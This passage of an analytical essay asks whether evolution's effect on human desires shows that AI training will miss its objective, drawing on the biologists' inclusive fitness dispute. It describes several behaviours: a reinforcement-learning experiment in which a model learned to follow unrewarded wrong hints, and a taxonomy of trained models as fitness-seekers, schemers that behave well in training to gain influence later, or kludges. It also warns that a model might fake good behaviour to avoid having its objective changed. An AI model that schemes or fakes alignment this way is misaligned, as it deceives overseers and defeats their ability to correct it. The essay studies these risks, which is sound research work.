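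The commenter also challenged the comparison between breeders and birds. A breeder chooses a colour, which determines the fitness of each allele, whereas in nature the environment determines which moths survive, and this determines the colour of the population. Survival and reproduction are therefore closer to being the target than any particular colour. Training can also reward different behaviour at different times without changing its objective. AlphaGo, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, might use a tactic that wins early in training and drop it once its opponents learn to counter it.

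Sotala answered that the bacteria are more like a Go program whose trainers reward it first for winning and then for losing. This comparison seems wrong because making the toxin is also a tactic, and only its usefulness changes. His better reply was that training pushed AlphaGo consistently towards winning, whereas evolution gave humans many competing motives, some only distantly connected with reproduction.

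He then separated two versions of the argument. Sotala accepted the weak version, which says that a drive that once served a purpose may stop serving it when circumstances change, so engineers cannot assume that an AI will keep to its intended goal. He rejected the strong version, which says that humans now do things completely divorced from what evolution selected them for, so one should expect an AI's behaviour to become unrecognizable too. He thought the strong version assumes that evolution optimized consistently for a single thing. The commenter replied that the weak version is the whole argument and is sufficient.

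Sotala and the commenter still disagreed about how far behaviour can change while the drives stay the same. The commenter distinguished drives that fix a particular action, such as breathing, from abstract ones, such as curiosity or the fear of death. Abstract drives leave the method to reasoning, the commenter argued, so they can suddenly produce something new, like the eradication of smallpox. Sotala answered that people in the distant past would have understood the wish to end a disease and might have celebrated those who did it. He argued that if an AI's goals changed only this much, people would generally be happy with the result.

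### Contact with the biologists' dispute

None of these exchanges discusses the controversy over Hamilton's rule or the 2010 article by Nowak, Tarnita and Wilson. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge only that evolution is more complicated than they present it. Cannell calls arguments over how to define evolution's objective "irrelevant and uninteresting". He describes an individual's IGF as a count of genetic patterns, including those the individual shares with other people, especially close kin. This comes close to the mistake of crediting an animal with all its relatives' offspring.

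Sotala comes closest to the biologists' own discussion, because he consulted two textbooks on evolution and defines the inclusive fitness of a genotype as the sum of its direct and indirect fitness. But he does not mention subtracting the offspring that its carriers have because of others' help, a step that biologists still dispute. He also gives a parent's care for its young as an example of indirect fitness, whereas biologists normally count an animal's own offspring as direct fitness.

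## What the biologists' dispute changes in the AI argument

When people say that evolution trained humans on inclusive genetic fitness, they may mean any of four things. One is only that selection kept the gene variants that spread. Another is that selection shaped humans to act as if they were maximizing inclusive fitness. Yudkowsky makes the stronger claim that evolution optimized one exact, simple quantity throughout. Cannell means the total number of humans or of copies of their genes. The biologists' dispute rules out some of these claims but does not affect others.

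### Selection kept the gene variants that spread

No biologist in the dispute denies this. *The inclusive fitness controversy* notes that both camps accept that kin selection occurs and disagree mainly about the value of Hamilton's framework for analysing it. The claim assumes only that offspring inherit genes and that carriers of some variants reproduce more than others. It doesn't assume that any quantity is maximized, so it doesn't require additive effects or small mutations.

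It also has an exact counterpart in AI training. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derived Price's equation for reinforcement learning, in which a model produces responses, receives a reward for each and becomes more likely to give responses that earned a high one. The members of the population are pairs of a prompt and a response. The counterpart of fitness, ω, is a pair's probability after a training step divided by its probability before. If s measures some trait of a response, such as agreeing with the user, the average level T of that trait changes by

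ΔT = Cov(ω, s) + E(ω Δs).

The last term is zero for traits that are visible in the text, because a given answer agrees with the user to the same degree whichever version of the model wrote it. Suppose half of a model's answers agree with the user, and a training step makes each of these 1.2 times as likely and all others 0.8 times as likely. The covariance is 0.5 × 1.2 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.1, so the share of agreeing answers rises from 50 to 60 per cent, regardless of what the engineers meant to reward.

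Soubki and colleagues tested the equation on a small language model that answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions. Each prompt included a hint, an answer that another person had suggested, but the reward depended only on whether the model's own answer was correct. Models whose training hints were right at least half the time learned to follow almost every wrong hint in the test. Each question had four options, so copying a hint that is right half the time earns the reward twice as often as guessing, and training can reinforce the habit in a model that often gets the arithmetic wrong. The sum of the covariances over the 100 training steps closely matched the measured change.

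The equation did not predict this result, because calculating ω requires the model as it is after the step. The regression form of Hamilton's rule has the same limitation. Soubki and colleagues also chose an awkward biological example of a trait that spreads without causing success, the male widowbird's long tail. In the experiment they cite, males with artificially lengthened tails had more mating success, so the tail seems to be a cause. The experiment with hints better illustrates how training can spread a trait that nobody rewarded.

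### Selection shaped humans to act as if maximizing inclusive fitness

Defenders of inclusive fitness accept, as an approximation, that organisms are designed to maximize it. Wild and West call this approximation "incredibly useful", and according to *Inclusive fitness is an indispensable approximation for understanding organismal design*, most biologists interested in design have held the view for decades. Allen, Nowak and Wilson reject it because they see no single quantity that all organisms are designed to maximize.

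Birch takes a middle position, defending inclusive fitness only as a standard for judging improvements. Behavioural ecologists often assume that the genes behind a trait are simple enough not to obstruct selection, an assumption they call the "phenotypic gambit". Birch points out in *The inclusive fitness controversy* that this is an opening bet rather than a finding. For humans, the claim assumes that the relevant desires evolved by small steps, in surroundings that stayed similar long enough, without too much interference from chance.

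The AI argument doesn't depend much on the word "inclusive". Gardner explains that where relatives do not affect one another, organisms should appear designed to maximize their personal fitness. A taste for sugar mostly affects the person who has it, so personal and inclusive fitness explain its evolution in the same way. The argument works just as well in *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), which makes it entirely in terms of "leaving more offspring", or personal fitness, without mentioning relatives.

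### Evolution optimized one exact and simple quantity

Yudkowsky made this claim in his 2022 list for MIRI. Neither camp of biologists thinks it is true of organisms, because even the defenders of inclusive fitness treat its maximization as an approximation.

Biologists have exact results, but none provides what Yudkowsky describes. The regression form of Hamilton's rule holds for any data, but the values of b and c change as the population changes. The average number of offspring left by an allele's carriers is simple and exact in a wide range of cases, but it is a property of the allele rather than of any individual carrier. Inclusive fitness does describe an individual organism, but it is exact only if effects on fitness are additive.

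Yudkowsky could answer that he meant the success of alleles. His claim would then be only that selection kept the variants that spread, which is uncontroversial, and his term "loss function" would be misleading. Engineers choose a loss function before training begins, but nobody chose an allele's growth rate, which biologists calculate afterwards from whatever happened to help its carriers in their surroundings.

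Sotala goes further in *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*, arguing that there was no constant objective, because selection favours one trait in one period and the opposite trait in another. This does not quite follow, because a constant objective is compatible with changing traits. If a species moves from a cold climate to a warm one and back, selection favours long fur, then short fur, then long fur again. But we can also describe selection as favouring a single rule throughout, to grow long fur when it is cold, and some animals do change their coats with the season. However, a rule that specified behaviour for every circumstance would be enormously long, and no species could carry all of it, because mutations degrade unused genes.

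### Evolution optimized the number of humans

This claim has the least support among biologists. Even group selection, as Wilson defended it, depends on some groups doing better than others, not on the total number of individuals. That total could be the objective only if selection between species had shaped humans more than selection within the species, or if the population had always had room to grow.

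Cannell thinks the choice of measure doesn't matter because humans are successful by any reasonable one. A reader who agreed with him proposed total body mass in the comments on *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*. The reader admitted that cattle do better than humans by this measure, but said this was only because humans breed them for food.

A population can also grow without selection. If it increases a thousandfold while every allele keeps its share, an allele with a frequency of 20 per cent will have a thousand times as many copies, but selection will not have changed its frequency.

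### A donor, an aunt and a mother

Suppose a man with two children could father ten more by donating sperm, without giving anything up. If he refused, the women would use another donor's sperm and still have ten children. Donating would raise the man's personal fitness from 2 to 12. His inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness would also rise by 10, because the other donor is a stranger, whose loss has a weight of zero. If the other donor were his full brother, the loss would count as 10 × 1/2 = 5, and these two measures would rise by 5 instead. Refusing therefore leaves the man lower on all three measures of his fitness than he could be, but the number of humans is the same either way.

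On Wild and West's reading, mothers' care does not stop children from counting toward their father's inclusive fitness, because that care is part of the average conditions under which men reproduce. A literal reading of Hamilton's phrase "all components" might exclude the ten children because other people raise them, but by that reasoning few fathers would have any inclusive fitness.

Suppose a woman can either have one child or help her full sister raise two more than the sister otherwise would. Of her sister's children, only the two extra ones count toward the woman's inclusive fitness. They count as 2 × 1/2 = 1, so she breaks even. Compared with having her own child, helping lowers her personal fitness by 1 and raises the number of humans by 1. If her help added three children instead of two, her inclusive fitness would be higher if she remained childless and helped.

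The third case is a mother of four who would have lost two of her children without her sister's help. Her personal fitness is 4, and her own children also contribute 4 to her folk inclusive fitness. Hamilton's wording suggests subtracting the effect of all the help she received, which leaves 2. On Wild and West's reading, we subtract only the effect of help beyond what an average mother receives. If relatives save one of the average mother's children, that leaves 3.

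These differences do not affect what the mother should do next if her decision cannot change the help she has already had. They can matter if she is considering a fifth child who would survive only with her sister's help. The table shows how each choice changes the four totals, assuming helping with the fifth child does not reduce the number of children the sister has herself.

| Choice | Personal fitness | Inclusive fitness | Folk inclusive fitness | Number of humans |
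|---|---|---|---|---|
| The man donates sperm | + 10 | + 10 | + 10 | 0 |
| The aunt has a child instead of helping | + 1 | 0 | 0 | − 1 |
| The mother has a fifth child | + 1 | 0 or + 1 | + 1 | + 1 |

The mother's inclusive fitness rises by 1 if such help is normal in her society. If the help is exceptional, the calculation subtracts the child again, so her inclusive fitness does not change.

### Which conclusions depend on the measure?

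The sperm donor example shows that people knowingly give up reproduction that would demand little of them, on every measure that applies to individuals. Donation does demand something, but if most men were trying to maximize any of these quantities, far more would volunteer than sperm banks could accept. The dispute over stripping, synergy and Hamilton's rule doesn't change this.

Ignorance of genetics only partly explains why humans did not evolve to want inclusive fitness. People have always understood what a grandchild is, and having many grandchildren is a fair approximation to any of the individual measures. Selection could have made this everyone's overriding aim, but the wish for descendants competes with the wish for comfort, status and much else. This partly answers the objection that humans could not have evolved to want inclusive fitness because their ancestors had no such concept,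 whereas an AI may already understand the objective its engineers want it to have.

How far people fall short depends on the measure. The aunt's childlessness lowers her personal fitness by one child but doesn't lower her inclusive fitness. Calculating the shortfall for a whole country would require knowing how many extra children survive because childless people help their relatives. Counting this help is unlikely to change the result much where most children survive anyway. Someone who could have had two children would need to be responsible for four additional nieces or nephews to make up the difference. But a falling birth rate alone doesn't measure how far people fall short of maximizing inclusive fitness.

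The claim that eight billion people prove evolution's success depends entirely on population size and can't be restated in terms of relative frequency. Cannell makes the more modest point that humans have not failed in the sense he cares about, because the species did not die out when it became intelligent. That is true on any measure, but most species that have not died out would pass the same test.

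The claim that evolution's objective was exact and simple holds only for the success of alleles, not for anything that an individual organism could be said to maximize.

### Synergy and frequency dependence

Most of the biologists' difficulties arise because the effects of social behaviours may not simply add together and because a behaviour's value may depend on how common it is. Someone making the AI argument can avoid both problems by replacing "evolution optimized inclusive fitness" with "evolution kept alleles whose carriers left more copies of them than average". The new wording covers every case of synergy, and people's indifference to sperm donation is just as striking under it.

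Engineers who train a single model on its own answers do not have to divide the credit for non-additive effects, as biologists do, because every reward belongs to that model. They would have to divide it if they rewarded several models for a joint result, as with the three ants that can move a caterpillar only together.

Frequency dependence does occur in training. Soubki and colleagues used a common method that compares each response with others to the same prompt. In its simplest form, the training signal is a response's reward minus the group's average. If one of eight answers is correct and gets a reward of 1 while the others get 0, the correct answer is 7/8 above average. If seven are correct, each is only 1/8 above average, and if all eight are correct, training reinforces none of them. But a correct answer never does worse than a wrong one, so in this kind of training, frequency affects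 the strength of selection but not its direction. Frequency did affect the direction in the earlier game with synergy, where helpers did worse than non-helpers when fewer than a third of the population helped and better when more did. The direction can also change when models train against one another, as Go programs do.

Frequency dependence raises a more serious problem for anyone who judges human minds by how many children people have. Selection can reduce average fitness, as when trees replace bushes and produce less fruit. So a low average may be a normal result of selection rather than a sign that people's desires no longer serve the purpose they evolved for. As with the donor, one has to ask whether an individual could have done better given what everyone else was doing.

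### The best case for each side

Those who think the biology matters can point out that Yudkowsky's argument depends on evolution having had an exact and simple objective. He claims that even such an objective failed to become the goal of the minds it produced, so engineers should not expect to do better with theirs. If evolution had no such objective for individuals, the failure in humans did not happen under especially favourable conditions. Selection worked under changing conditions, and genes often hindered it, so the biology does not rule out Sotala's conclusion that engineers who reward one thing consistently might do better.

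The other side can reply that the biologists' measures differ too little to matter here. Where inclusive fitness is a good approximation, the disputed terms are tiny compared with the main effects. The man who refuses to donate gives up ten children, or five on the least favourable count, and no correction for synergy would bring that near zero. For hundreds of thousands of years, selection favoured people whose desires led to more descendants, whether or not one includes their relatives' descendants. Yet none of these quantities became the aim that governs human life. Engineers who select for results may likewise get a mind that produces those results for reasons of its own.

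The second case is the stronger argument that such a mismatch can happen, while the first is the stronger argument against treating it as nearly certain. Yudkowsky needs to show more than that a mismatch is possible, because he uses the human example to dismiss whole classes of proposals. Without the exact and simple objective, he has one example of a mismatch under messy conditions, which is a reason for caution but a poor guide to how often mismatches occur.

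Some objections to the analogy do not involve fitness. *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Pope, 2023) explains humanity's sudden rise by the difference in speed between evolution and learning. If a brain adjusts itself twice a second for 20 years, it makes about 1.2 billion adjustments in a generation, while evolution takes one step. For most of history, nearly everything an animal learned was lost when it died. Once humans could pass on even a ten-thousandth of what they learned, culture advanced about 100,000 times as fast as their genes. Engineers do not train AI by running billions of learning steps inside each training step and then discarding what was learned.

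The strength of Pope's argument does not depend on how biologists define inclusive fitness. Pope argues mainly against a sudden leap in AI ability with the same kind of cause as humanity's. Pope still thinks progress could become very fast if AIs contribute to AI research, though less abruptly than in the human case. The argument about culture also does not explain why human desires differ from what selection favoured, since a taste for sugar would mislead people in a world of cheap sweets no matter how slowly that world had arrived.

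### What past behaviour reveals about a goal

Even if every biologist agreed that humans evolved to act as if maximizing inclusive fitness, this would be weak evidence about what people want. Suppose our ancestors always chose the sweetest food on offer, in surroundings where sweet food was always nourishing. A person who wanted sweetness, a person who wanted energy and a person who wanted descendants would all have made the same choices. Those choices are equally likely under each explanation, so observing them gives no reason to prefer one, no matter how many are observed in the same surroundings.

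Telling these goals apart requires a situation in which they lead to different choices, or some knowledge of how the mind works inside. For example, people who adopt a stranger's baby commonly love it as their own, which would make no sense if they loved children for the sake of their genes.

AI researchers face the same difficulty with trained models. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* distinguishes three kinds of motivation that training might produce. A fitness-seeker aims for whatever makes training favour it, such as the reward itself. A schemer has a different goal and behaves well in training because this will give it influence later. A kludge has a collection of narrower motives that together happen to produce the rewarded behaviour. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* points out that the best-adapted versions of all three behave alike in training, so engineers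 cannot tell from that behaviour which one they have made.

Humans are closest to the kludge. They have hunger, lust, jealousy and love of children, each of which used to contribute to reproduction. But this may be because, as Cannell suggested, a brain has too little computing power to work out how every action affects fitness. A large AI model may know a great deal about its own training and need little computation to reason about what earns reward. The human case is therefore little help in judging whether such a model would end up as a kludge, a fitness-seeker or a schemer.

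Engineers can at least set up situations in which the possible goals lead to different behavior. In the arithmetic experiment, following the hint and answering correctly gave the same result whenever the hint was right, so Soubki and colleagues tested the models with hints they knew were wrong. Contraception and sperm banks are a similar test for humans, who have no reason to disguise their motives from evolution. But *Deep Learning for Physicists* warns that a model that understands its training could behave as its engineers wish during training so that they do not change its objective.
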